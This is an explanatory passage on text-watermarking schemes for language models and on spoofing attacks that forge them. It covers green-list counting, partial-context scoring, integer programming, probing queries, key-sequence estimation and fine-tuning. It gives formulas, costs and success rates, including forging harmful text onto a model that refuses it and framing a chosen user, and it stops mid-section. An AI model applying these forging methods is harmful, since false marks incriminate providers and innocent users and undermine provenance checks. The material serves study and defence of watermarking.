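# Spoofing attacks on text watermarks: how marks are forged, and what changes when a mark carries a message

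## How a text watermark is written, read and forged

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in text written by a large language model. The provider, the company that runs the model, adds the pattern as the model writes. Anyone with the provider's secret number, called the key, can test any text for it. A zero-bit watermark can only be present or absent, while a multi-bit watermark also carries a short message, usually an ID for the account that requested the text, so that the provider can trace harmful text to the person behind it.

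Scrubbing attacks remove the watermark from a text, typically by paraphrase, so that machine writing can pass as human. In spoofing, or forging, someone without the key produces a text whose mark wrongly attributes it to a model or a user. Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, consider forgery worse than scrubbing, since a forged mark can incriminate a company or user who had nothing to do with the text.

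Providers can recognise their models' text in other ways, but these have drawbacks. A provider could store every output and look up suspicious passages, but it would have to keep everyone's conversations. It could also train a classifier to tell machine prose from human prose, but such classifiers do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag writing by some groups, such as non-native speakers, more often than others (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). A watermark needs no archive, and the provider can calculate in advance how often the detection test will flag unwatermarked text.

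### Choosing the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token k is exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over all tokens i, where l_i is the score of token i. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

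The provider embeds the watermark in that random draw. When several continuations are about equally good, the provider can influence the choice without making the text worse, but when only one continuation will do, there is no choice to influence. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who developed a watermark at OpenAI, gave two examples of the second case on the podcast AXRP (2023). A model that lists the first 200 prime numbers has almost no choices to make, and after "The ball rolls down the" it puts more than 99% of the probability on "hill". Researchers measure this freedom as entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on one. Low-entropy text can hold only a weak mark, which limits forgers as much as providers.

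### Favouring a green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes what has become the most widely studied scheme. Before each token, the provider's software takes four steps.

1. It takes the context, meaning the last h tokens of the text so far, and feeds it together with the key into a pseudorandom function. Such a function always returns the same output for the same input, yet its outputs look random to anyone without the key.
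2. It uses that output to shuffle the vocabulary, and puts a fraction γ (gamma) of the tokens on a green list. The other tokens are red.
3. It multiplies the probability of every green token by e^δ, where δ (delta) sets the strength of the mark, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It draws the next token from the altered probabilities.

A green token whose original probability was p thus ends up with e^δ · p / Z, and a red one with p / Z, where Z is the total before rescaling. (In practice the software adds δ to the scores of the green tokens before the softmax, which comes to the same thing.)

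The boost changes the probabilities much more when several tokens are plausible than when one is nearly certain. With δ = 2, a common setting, e^δ is about 7.4. If the green tokens at some context together hold 25% of the probability, the boost raises their share to 71%. But if the model has just written "Barack" and gives "Obama" a probability of 99%, then "Obama" keeps about 93% even if it is red and every other token is green.

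Reading the mark takes the key but not the model. The detector goes through the text, recomputes the green list at every position and counts the green tokens. Call the count g and the number of tokens T. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit green by chance about γT times, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detection score says how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that expectation:

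z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

In an unmarked text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, we would expect 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 90, then z = (90 − 50) / 6.1, or about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest accepting a text as marked when z exceeds 4. At that threshold, the detector wrongly accepts about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts, which is its false-positive rate.

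By the same arithmetic, a forger needs 75 green tokens in a text of 200 to push z past 4. That is 37.5%, compared with 25% expected by chance and 45% from the genuine model in the example. A forger can therefore be wrong about many green lists, or not know them, and still produce text that passes as watermarked.

How reliably the detector catches genuine marked text depends on δ and on the text's entropy. In tests with the open model OPT-1.3B, on roughly 500 texts of about 200 tokens each with γ = 0.25, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 99.4% of the marked texts at δ = 2 but only 72.9% at δ = 1, and flagged no human text at either setting. The misses were mostly passages that the model had memorised or that followed a template. Repetition can cause false positives. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that often repeats "Barack Obama" will collect many green tokens by chance.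 Counting each repeated sequence only once fixes this, and also prevents a forger from raising a text's score by repeating a green phrase.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up by Kirchenbauer and others, treats the context length h as a design choice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a context of one token gives 50,000 green lists, and a context of two gives 2.5 billion. A longer context gives a forger more lists to learn, but it also makes the mark brittle, because changing one token scrambles the green lists for the next h positions. The Unigram scheme, at one extreme, ignores the context and uses a single fixed list. The SelfHash variant uses the three preceding tokens and the candidate token itself.

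### Letting the key make the draw

The green-list rule alters the model's probabilities, and a high δ can make the prose worse. A second family of watermarks leaves the probabilities unchanged and replaces only the source of randomness. Scott Aaronson described this idea publicly in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. The server still draws each token, but pseudorandomly, using a function that depends on the key. If several tokens are equally probable, it picks the one with the highest function value. The choice looks random to someone without the key.

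Aaronson stated the general rule on AXRP. For each candidate token i, the server uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number r_i between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest value of r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the token's probability, so an unlikely token needs an r_i close to 1 to be picked. For example, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9, their values are 0.42 and 0.59, and the server picks the less likely token. If that token's number were 0.8 instead, its value would be 0.33 and the server would pick the other token.

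Taking logarithms shows why each token still comes up as often as it should. The token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i) is also the one with the smallest −ln(r_i) / p_i. When r_i is uniform between 0 and 1, this quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p_i. The rule therefore picks the token whose event happens first, which is token i with probability exactly p_i because the rates add up to 1.

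To read the mark, the detector recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1−r)). Each term averages 1 in unmarked text. The average is higher in marked text because the watermark favors tokens with a large r. For example, a token that had a probability of one half contributes 1.5 on average. Because of the entropy limit, a token that was nearly certain contributes about 1 on average whether or not the text is marked. The number of tokens needed for a confident verdict grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token.

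SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, belongs to the same family. Large providers now mark their chatbots' text with schemes of this kind. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson traces Claude's scheme back through SynthID to his own proposal. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The key and the last four tokens determine several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three such functions, the software draws eight candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, duplicates allowed, and pairs them off. The first function decides the four first-round matches, the second decides the semi-finals, and the third decides the final. A coin toss breaks ties, and the overall winner becomes the next token. The deployed design has more rounds (the published experiments mostly use 30). The detector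 averages the scores of the tokens in a text, and the average for unmarked text is about one half.

Researchers call such schemes distortion-free, but they preserve token probabilities only on average over keys. In a tournament with a single match between two draws, suppose token A has a probability of 80% and token B has 20%. If B scores 1 and A scores 0, B wins unless both draws produce A, so B comes out 36% of the time. If the scores are reversed, B wins only when both draws produce B, which happens 4% of the time. If the scores are equal, B keeps its 20%. The four combinations of scores are equally likely, so B's average probability is still 20%. But as long as the provider keeps one key, the scores in a given context stay fixed, and B might have a 36% probability every time that context recurs. A distortion-free mark leaves the quality of the prose intact, but there may still be a preference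 for a forger to find.

Some schemes fit neither family neatly. They change the probabilities in each context, as a green list does, but the changes cancel out on average over keys. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts them in a separate class.

### Adding a message to the mark

A zero-bit watermark can show that a certain model wrote a text, but not which of the model's users, who may number many thousands, generated it. In *Advancing Beyond Identification*, Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2023) proposed MPAC (multi-bit watermark via position allocation) to trace a text to one user without storing anyone's queries. MPAC is a small addition to the green-list rule and has become a standard target for attacks on multi-bit marks.

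In its simplest, binary form, MPAC uses the key and the context to select one position in the message and to split the vocabulary into two halves, half 0 and half 1. The software then looks up the bit at that position and multiplies the probabilities in the matching half by e^δ. In the notation of *Pin It on Anyone* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026), the green list at context c consists of every token v for which C(c, v) = m_J(c). Here C(c, v) is the hidden half to which the token belongs, J(c) is the hidden position, and m is the message. The zero-bit scheme is the special case of a one-bit message that never changes.

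Suppose an account has the 4-bit message 1011 and the context is a single token. The model has just written "river". The key and the word "river" select position 2 and put "rose" and "froze" in half 0, and "flooded" and "fell" in half 1. The bit at position 2 is 0, so half 0 gets the boost, and the model writes "rose". The key and "rose" then select position 4 and split the vocabulary again. The bit at position 4 is 1, so half 1 gets the boost. For another account with the message 1111, the boost after "river" would have gone to "flooded" and "fell", while the boost after "rose" would have been the same.

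The decoder reverses the procedure. For each token in the text it recomputes the position and the split from the key and the context, and records one vote at that position for the half in which the token lies. The majority at each position gives the bit. A text of 40 tokens might produce these votes:

| Position | Votes for half 0 | Votes for half 1 | Decoded bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
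| 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

The decoder returns 1011, although 11 of the 40 tokens counted toward the wrong value. Position 3 received only eight votes, and moving two of them would flip the bit, while position 4 could lose two and comfortably keep its value. A zero-bit detector would pool all 40 tokens into a single count, but MPAC divides them among the positions, so a longer message leaves fewer votes for each bit.

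A majority vote also produces a message for any text, including one that a person wrote. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier evaluations for measuring how well the decoder recovers a message from text already known to carry one, when most texts that a provider will check carry none. The provider therefore also needs to test whether a text is marked. MPAC does this by adding up the winning votes, 29 out of 40 in the example, and comparing the total with the total expected by chance. That chance total is higher than in the zero-bit case because the decoder picks the larger pile of votes at each position. With ten votes at each of four positions, an unmarked text will have about 25 winning votes out of 40. The longer the message, the more this inflates the scores of unmarked texts. Yoo and colleagues found that at a false-positive rate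 of 1 in 1,000, their detector caught 98% of marked texts when the message had 8 bits and 91% when it had 32.

Yoo and colleagues' main experiments used four lists, each a quarter of the vocabulary. The software rewrites the message in base 4, so 8 bits become four digits, and the digit at the selected position decides which list to favour. Position allocation also works with distortion-free marks. For Aaronson's rule, they keep the numbers r_i when the selected bit is 0 and replace each with 1 − r_i when it is 1, so tokens with high values under one bit have low values under the other.

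Another design, Cycle-Shift, uses no positions. It permutes the vocabulary with the key and then rotates the permutation by an amount equal to the whole message, so each message effectively has its own key. To decode, the provider tries every possible message and keeps the one that fits best. This is practical for short messages, but each added bit doubles the work.

### What a forger may want

Papers define spoofing differently. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) describes it as building a model that imitates the watermarked one and then using it to write malicious text. Li and colleagues count any forged text that the detector accepts but the genuine watermarking process did not write. This wider definition is more useful because a forger can succeed without training a model. However, it doesn't specify the forger's goal, and with a multi-bit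 watermark there are three possible goals.

A forger's easiest aim is to make the detector declare that the provider's model wrote the text. Against a zero-bit watermark, there is nothing more to gain. The obvious victim is the provider. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if OpenAI published its key. He imagined a rival company building a chatbot to say horrible things and watermarking its output to prove that OpenAI said them. Aaronson agreed that the key had to stay secret for this reason. But Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, forged marks without the key, just by querying the watermarked model. They warn that forgery can damage the provider's reputation and that, once forgeries circulate at scale, a positive result no longer proves anything, which makes the watermark worthless to everyone who relied on it. Forgery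 can also hurt private individuals. If someone rewrites a student's honest essay so that it tests positive, the student may have to answer for cheating.

A more ambitious forger wants the decoder to return any message that belongs to a user. Someone might do this to publish harmful text and have another person investigated for it. How much harder it is than forging a positive detection depends on what share of the possible messages the provider has assigned to users. A 16-bit message has 65,536 possible values. If the provider has 1,000 accounts, a forgery that decodes to a random message will match a real one about 1.5% of the time, and the provider can dismiss the rest as errors or attempted fraud. If every value belongs to an account, every forgery that passes the test for presence will be traced to a customer. Yoo and colleagues expect providers to ban the users they trace and to work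 with law enforcement, so a false trace could have serious consequences for the customer named. It also shields the real author, and after a few known mistakes any guilty user can plausibly deny a correct trace.

The forger's most demanding aim is to make a text carry the message that belongs to one chosen user, perhaps a rival or a journalist. A random message would match a given 16-bit identifier once in 65,536 attempts, so the forger cannot rely on chance and must get every bit right. Batorski and colleagues call this aim targeted displacement and report that a forger can achieve it without the key. In their definition, the forger rewrites a text that carries one message so that the decoder returns another, while the meaning stays the same. Preserving the meaning matters in practice because a false accusation needs a text that says the incriminating thing.

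### What a forger may have

Nearly all research on forgery assumes that the attacker knows how the scheme works but doesn't have the key. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Studies differ widely in what else they assume the forger knows or can do, so a success rate means little without the assumptions behind it.

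| What the forger has | What it consists of | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Marked samples | Text from the watermarked model, usually answers to the forger's own queries | Showing which tokens appear more often than they should |
| The base model, or unmarked text from it | The same model without the watermark | A baseline against which the excess stands out |
| Token probabilities | The numbers behind each draw, in addition to the token drawn | Showing the tilt at a context directly, with no need to count many draws |
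| Detector answers | A verdict on any text the forger submits | Checking a forgery and correcting it before use |
| Accounts | Access to the model under one or more known messages | Showing how the favoured tokens change with the message |

Marked samples are the easiest to get, since any customer can collect them. Jovanović and colleagues' attack uses only these samples and an unrelated open model, which writes the text and substitutes for the missing baseline. They note that a forger may have a better baseline, because large collections of pre-watermark chatbot answers exist for several commercial models. Their main experiments give the forger no access to the detector. When they do consider access, they assume the detector answers only yes or no, because returning the exact z-score would reveal the green lists.

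Access to token probabilities is a much stronger assumption. Li and colleagues compare five methods for learning a watermark's preferences, and only one requires it. The attack by Batorski and colleagues also requires it, along with the base model and at least one account whose message the forger knows, but it doesn't require access to the decoder. They argue that these requirements are realistic for a watermarked service built on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For a closed model, they say the threat comes from insiders.

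A forger's method depends largely on what they have access to. *RLSpoofer* (2026) sorts existing attacks into three groups along these lines. A forger with a single marked text can make small edits without removing the mark (piggyback spoofing). One with access to the detector can search for wording that it accepts as marked. One who can send many queries to the watermarked model can learn from the answers which wording it favors, then write new text that follows the same patterns.

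## Learning the hidden word preferences from watermarked text

A green list is secret, but the same context leads to the same list as long as the provider keeps one key. A forger who collects enough watermarked text will therefore see some words follow a given context more often than they normally would, and can imitate these preferences without learning the key. Jovanović and colleagues call this watermark stealing.

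### Counting pairs of words

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, tried an early version of this attack on the open model OPT-1.3B. The model used the basic green-list watermark with a context of one token, so each green list depended only on the preceding word. The researchers queried the model one million times, counted which words followed which, and used the counts to estimate green lists for 181 of the most common English words. They then built a tool that shows a writer which next words are probably green, so that the writer can compose "watermarked" text by hand.

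The detector's AUROC is the chance that it gives a random watermarked text a higher score than a random human-written one. It was 99.8% before the attack and fell to 1.3% when the human-written texts came from people using the tool. At 1.3%, the detector almost always scored the forgeries higher than the model's genuine output.

The attack had practical limits. It took one million queries, and a person had to write every forged text. The researchers used only 181 words, which gave them 181 × 181 = 32,761 pairs to count, while a full vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion. The most important limit is that counting pairs only works if the green list depends on a single preceding token.

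### How a longer context starves the count

A forger has to see a context many times to learn its green list. Suppose a token has a 10% probability in some context before watermarking, the green tokens together have 25%, and δ = 2. If the token is green, the watermark raises its probability to 28%. If it is red, its probability drops to about 4%. After seeing the context 100 times, the forger can expect to have seen the token about 28 times if it is green and 4 times if it is red, a difference that is easy to detect. Rare tokens are harder to classify, because one with a 0.1% probability before watermarking will probably not appear in 100 sightings, whatever its colour. The forger therefore learns mainly about words that fit the context well, but those are also the words a natural-sounding forgery needs.

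The average number of times each possible context appears in the collected text falls quickly as the context gets longer. Jovanović and colleagues collected 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens each, or at most 24 million tokens. With a context of one token, there are 50,000 possible contexts, so each appears up to 480 times on average. With a context of four tokens, there are 50,000⁴ (about 6 × 10¹⁸) possible contexts, or about 260 billion for every token collected.

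These averages exaggerate the problem somewhat, because most combinations of four tokens never occur in real language, while stock phrases such as "one of the most" are common. A forger can learn the lists that follow these phrases. But much of any new text consists of four-token sequences that the forger has never seen and therefore has no counts for.

### Scoring tokens over partial contexts

Jovanović and colleagues found a way around this shortage for SelfHash, the green-list variant that looks at the three preceding tokens and the candidate token itself. Earlier work had considered it safe from forgery. SelfHash gives every token a fixed number H, its hash. To decide whether a candidate T is green after the tokens T₁, T₂ and T₃, it computes a seed for the pseudorandom function, where ξ is the key:

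seed = min{H(T₁), H(T₂), H(T₃), H(T)} · ξ · H(T)

The minimum selects only one of the four tokens, so the colour of T depends on T and at most one of the three predecessors the scheme uses. A forger who can work out which predecessor matters can pool all the occurrences of that predecessor, regardless of the tokens next to it.

The forger first sends the watermarked model ordinary prompts (the researchers used news text) and goes through the answers four tokens at a time. For each group, the forger records the fourth token against the set of the three before it, and against every smaller subset, down to the empty set. The order within a set doesn't matter, because the minimum is the same in any order. The forger then makes the same counts on ordinary text, which another model can supply by answering the same prompts.

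Now write p̂_w(T | ctx) for the share of times that T follows the set ctx in the marked text, and p̂_b(T | ctx) for its share in the ordinary text. The score of T is

s(T, ctx) = ½ · min( p̂_w(T | ctx) / p̂_b(T | ctx), 2 ) if the ratio is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

A token at least twice as common in marked text as in ordinary text gets the top score of 1. An equally common token gets 0.5, and a less common one gets 0. The forger also enters 0 where the counts are too small to trust, so a 0 may only mean that there is no evidence. Capping the ratio at 2 keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating, but a cap of 4 worked better on one set of writing prompts, where 90% of forgeries succeeded, compared with 82% for a cap of 2 and 76% for a cap of 20.

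Next, the forger has to guess which of the three preceding tokens has the smallest hash. If "river" has a smaller hash than "old", then the tokens that score well when both words are present should resemble those that score well when "river" is present, whatever its neighbours. The researchers make this comparison with cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two lists of numbers are. Calling the winner T_min, they combine three scores into one:

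s* = [ s(T, {T₁, T₂, T₃}) + 0.5 · s(T, {T_min}) + 0.25 · s(T, {}) ] / 1.75

The last term covers the case where the candidate itself has the smallest hash. Its colour is then the same in every context, so if it is green, it will be more common throughout the marked text.

In this example with invented counts, the last three tokens are "the", "old" and "river", and "river" is T_min. The forger has 10 million tokens of marked text and 10 million of ordinary text. All three tokens appeared together 20 times in the marked text and 25 times in the ordinary text. "River" was among the last three tokens 400 times in the marked text and 500 times in the ordinary text. The table lists the marked count first.

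| Next token | After "the", "old" and "river" | With "river" among the last three | In the whole collection | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 6 of 20, 4 of 25: score 0.94 | 60 of 400, 50 of 500: score 0.75 | 6,000, 5,000: score 0.60 | 0.84 |
| froze | 1 of 20, 0 of 25: too few, score 0 | 24 of 400, 15 of 500: score 1.00 | 1,100, 1,000: score 0.55 | 0.36 |
| flooded | 1 of 20, 3 of 25: score 0 | 20 of 400, 50 of 500: score 0 | 1,800, 2,000: score 0 | 0 |

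For "rose", the combined score is (0.94 + 0.5 · 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.60) / 1.75 = 0.84. The counts for the full context give no information about "froze", but the partial context still shows that it is probably green after "river".

The forger writes the text with a different, unwatermarked model, adding 7.5 · s* to each token's score before the softmax. In the example, this multiplies the weight of "rose" by about 530 and that of "froze" by about 15, and leaves that of "flooded" unchanged. The model will then almost certainly write "rose" unless the word's original probability was very low. The researchers also penalise any token that would complete a four-token sequence already in the text, because the detector ignores repeats. Using −7.5 instead makes the model avoid green tokens, which helps to scrub a watermark.

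### How well the stolen scores work

The researchers attacked Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and in their main tests used Mistral-7B, another open model, to write the forgeries. The 30,000 queries would have cost $42 at the ChatGPT prices of the time. A forgery had to answer a given prompt, for example to write a book report, and averaged about 450 tokens. It counted as a success only if it passed two tests:

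- The detector accepted it at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary texts.
- GPT-4 gave it an average of at least 6.5 out of 10 for style, consistency and accuracy.

On SelfHash, between 80% and 87% of the forgeries passed both tests, depending on the prompts and the size of the Llama model. When other models generated the text, the rate ranged from 55% to 95%. The attack also succeeded 79% to 97% of the time against Unigram and two schemes with a context of one token, the basic green list and a version that bans red tokens outright. The researchers used a strong watermark throughout, with δ = 4, which multiplies the weight of green tokens by 55. A weaker watermark would have been harder to learn from the counts.

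The forgeries didn't need a high share of green tokens to pass this threshold. In a 450-token text, just over 31% is enough, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But the forger knows some contexts much better than others, which leaves traces in the forged text that a provider can look for.

Two further results show that a longer context clearly makes forgery harder. When the researchers dropped the partial contexts and used only the counts for all three preceding tokens, success on SelfHash fell from around 80% to below 50%, at a much stricter false-positive rate of one in a million. They also attacked a variant that adds up the hashes of the three preceding tokens instead of taking the minimum. Every token then affects the list, so partial contexts don't help. Success fell, but the forger still succeeded about half the time, with rates of 54% to 77% with Mistral-7B and 39% to 56% with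 Gemma-7B against the larger Llama model. Some of this drop may be because the researchers had designed the attack around SelfHash.

The forger's success rate levelled off at around 10,000 queries, which would have cost about $14. A provider can try to make the preferences harder to learn by switching between keys, since a preference only repeats while the key stays the same. But when the researchers picked one of four keys at random for each answer, which left about 7,500 answers per key, the forger still succeeded 68% of the time on writing prompts and 73% on harmful ones.

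A forger can make a provider appear to have produced harmful text that its model consistently refuses to write. The larger Llama model refused every harmful request, while Mistral-7B refused only 4%. The forger learned the watermark from Llama's harmless answers and then used Mistral to write harmful texts, which passed as often as the harmless ones. A forger can also start from an existing text. A paraphrasing model steered by the stolen scores put a false mark on given texts at least 74% of the time.

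### When the forger has to guess the rule

Jovanović and colleagues assume that the forger knows the scheme and lacks only the key. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops part of this assumption. Its forger doesn't know which of the preceding tokens decide the green list, so the forger counts the same texts in eight ways, one for each subset of the last three tokens. Unlike the earlier attack, this one tracks each token's position, so "river" directly before the candidate and "river" three tokens back are different contexts.

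The forger chooses one of the eight sets of scores for each token it writes. It considers only the tokens that are most likely under its own model at that point, and picks the set that places the largest share of its total score on tokens that often followed this context in the marked text. Averaging all eight sets would mix the useful scores with noise from wrong guesses about the rule.

One of their experiments shows how counting over a longer context can weaken a forgery. The watermark used only the last token. When the forger counted what followed that token alone, the AUC (the same measure as the AUROC, now comparing forgeries with ordinary text) was 0.997, meaning that the detector almost always gave the forgery the higher score. When the forger counted what followed each ordered group of three tokens, with the same texts and watermark, the AUC was 0.584, not far above the 0.5 of a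 coin toss, because splitting the data among so many contexts left too little in each.

The same experiment shows that a provider gains little from a long window if the rule uses only one token in it. The results suggest that in some of the tested variants, the green list depended on a single token two or three places back. Counts based on the token in the right position gave AUCs of 0.994 and 0.993, as good as with a one-token context. With a window of four, the best AUC fell to 0.62, probably because the forger looked at only three preceding tokens and the green list depended on the fourth, rather than because of a lack of data.

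The new attack also makes better use of small collections of marked text. Zhang and colleagues gave both methods 10,000 marked texts and used them to generate 200-token forgeries, with Qwen2.5-7B as the forger's model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector accepted 36% to 48% of the new method's forgeries on a green-list watermark, compared with 6% to 19% for the older one. The new method did as well with 2,000 texts as the older one did with 10,000. Jovanović and colleagues had reported 80% for the older method with more text and longer forgeries, so its success rate depends heavily on the conditions. Neither method did well against SynthID-Text, where the detector accepted at most 13% of the forgeries.

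### Solving for the whole list at once

Counting treats each token separately. A forger could instead fine-tune a model on the marked text so that it learns the preferences, or search for the single green list that best fits all the texts together. Zhaoxi Zhang and others searched for such a list in 2024 using mixed-integer programming, a standard method for problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. As Li and colleagues describe it, the attacker uses marked and reference texts to set up an optimisation problem, then solves it to estimate which tokens are green.

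The simplest case is a scheme such as Unigram, which has one fixed list. Each token gets an unknown that is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. The unknowns for all the tokens in a text should add up to about γ times the text's length if it is ordinary, and well over that if it is marked. A solver then searches for the zeros and ones that best fit these conditions. Because every text constrains many tokens at once, a token that happens to be frequent in one marked text won't look green if other texts contradict it.

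According to Li and colleagues, the attacker doesn't need the prompts behind the texts, live access to the model, or token probabilities. They class the method as a tool for scrubbing, but an attacker can also forge the mark by favoring the words that a scrubber would avoid. The attack again becomes harder as the number of lists grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a single fixed list has 50,000 unknowns, while separate lists for each preceding token would have 2.5 billion in total. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) likewise concludes that more varied and complex green lists still hinder this kind of attack.

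### Asking about chosen contexts

All of these methods depend on the contexts that occur in the collected text. A forger with live access to the model can instead choose a context and test it directly. In Wu and Chandrasekaran's attack, SCTS, they prompted the model to choose among candidate tokens and used its preferences to map which tokens were green and which were red. Li and colleagues list SCTS as a scrubbing attack that replaces green tokens with red ones.

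De-mark, which Ruibo Chen and others presented in 2025, uses structured queries both to scrub watermarks and to forge them. The attacker sends prompts designed to show how the watermark treats particular tokens, and estimates from the answers which ones it favours. The queries may also reveal the scheme's settings. The forger can then favour the same tokens in new text. Of the stealing methods that Li and colleagues compare, only De-mark requires the model's token probabilities, which many services don't show.

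A forger who can see the model's probabilities needs many fewer samples, and one who can choose the contexts doesn't have to cover the enormous number of possible ones. A forged text of 450 tokens passes through at most 450 contexts, and in principle the forger could query only those. A long context is therefore a much weaker defence against someone who can query the model freely and see its probabilities than against someone who has only a collection of old answers.

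Li and colleagues tested De-mark's forgeries of green-list watermarks with the detector set to a false-positive rate of about 1%. The detector identified 98% to 100% of the forgeries as watermarked, but only 47% to 64% also scored at least 3 from Prometheus, a language model that grades writing. Many of the forgeries that fooled the detector were therefore poor texts, and a provider accused of writing them could cite their quality in its defense.

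### Estimating a fixed key sequence

The attacks on green lists look for changes in how often words appear. Jovanović and colleagues suggested that distortion-free watermarks might be harder to steal for this reason, although they warned that such schemes preserve probabilities only on average over keys. *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models* (Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues, 2025) attacks a scheme by Kuditipudi and others that has a different weakness, because its random numbers don't depend on the context. The provider prepares a fixed sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, written ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, and uses them in order as the model writes. If the provider reuses the sequence, the same number is used to choose the word at the same position in every text.

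Reynolds and colleagues simplified the problem by dividing the vocabulary into two groups and recording only which group each token came from. Let q be the total probability of the first group at position j. The watermark outputs a 1 if ξ_j is greater than q, and a 0 otherwise. Each output therefore gives the forger a bound on the secret number. Suppose four texts show the following at the same position:

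| Probability q | Output | What the forger learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | ξ_j is above 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 0 | ξ_j is at most 0.55 |
| 0.42 | 1 | ξ_j is above 0.42 |
| 0.47 | 0 | ξ_j is at most 0.47 |

The number must lie between 0.42 and 0.47, and the forger takes the midpoint, 0.445. More texts narrow the interval, typically to a width of about 0.02 after a hundred texts if q varies evenly between 0 and 1.

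The calculation gets harder if the provider starts each text at a different place in the sequence. The researchers handle this with integer programming. For each text, the program has a yes-or-no variable for every possible starting point, and exactly one must be yes. The program can also discard a limited number of texts, in case someone has edited them.

They tested the attack on OPT-125M, a very small language model, with a key sequence of 256 numbers and 100 prompts. Sequences generated with the estimated key passed the detector after about 20 outputs, as did sequences from the real key. Shifting the starting point by two places made little difference. When they corrupted 5% of the data, a forgery needed more than 45 outputs to pass. The detector's threshold was lenient, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

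The attack makes strong assumptions. The provider has to reuse the key sequence, and the forger has to know how the vocabulary is divided and how much probability the first group held at every position of every sample. Getting those probabilities requires access to them through the provider or a copy of the model. The test also covered only sequences of zeros and ones, and Reynolds and colleagues leave extending it to a full vocabulary for later work. The method would not carry over directly to SynthID-Text or Aaronson's scheme, because both compute new random numbers from the key and the preceding tokens. There is no fixed sequence to recover, so a forger has to find contexts that repeat.

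## Training a model to imitate the watermark

The stealing attacks described so far estimate which tokens the watermark favours and add that estimate to another model's scores. A forger can instead fine-tune a language model by training it further on marked text alone. The model then starts to favour the same tokens and writes marked text by itself.

### Why the mark carries over

Training raises the probability of whichever token came next in the training text. If the watermark raises a green token's probability from 10% to 28% in some context, a model trained on enough marked examples of that context will learn to give the token about 28%. Ordinary sampling from the model will then produce the same excess of green tokens. The forger doesn't need an explicit green list because the model's parameters already encode the raised probabilities.

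*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect, known as radioactivity, as a tool for providers who suspect that someone has trained a model on their output. The researchers used Llama-2-chat-7B to generate 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, under a green-list watermark with a context of two tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. When only 5% of the training text was marked, they could still detect its influence with a p-value below 1 in 100,000. The p-value is the chance of a score at least this high without any watermark.

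This is much easier than forging a text. The provider in that test scored 225,000 predictions in contexts where the mark was likely to show, while a forger has to make the detector flag a single text of a few hundred tokens. The student model also learns the mark only in contexts that occurred in its training data. The green lists for different contexts are unrelated, so the student has to memorise each one separately and can't generalise as it would with grammar.

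A longer context therefore weakens the inherited mark. Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on marked text and tested 30,000 tokens of each student's output. The typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a context of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. If a quarter of the vocabulary was green, as in their main experiments, the first two values mean that roughly 28.5% and 26.6% of the tokens were green. A 200-token forgery needs 37.5% to reach a z-score of 4. The test somewhat understates the mark because it counts each sequence only once, which leaves out repeats of the common phrases a student learns best. The students had also trained on only about 16 million tokens.

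Multi-bit marks also carry over to the student model. When Sander and colleagues marked the training text with MPAC, they could recover the message from the student's output. Accuracy rose with the share of marked training text and fell as the message grew from 8 to 32 bits.

### Learning from probabilities or from samples

In distillation, a student model learns from the output of another model, the teacher. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether distillation could produce students whose individual texts the detector would identify as watermarked. They compared two kinds of training.

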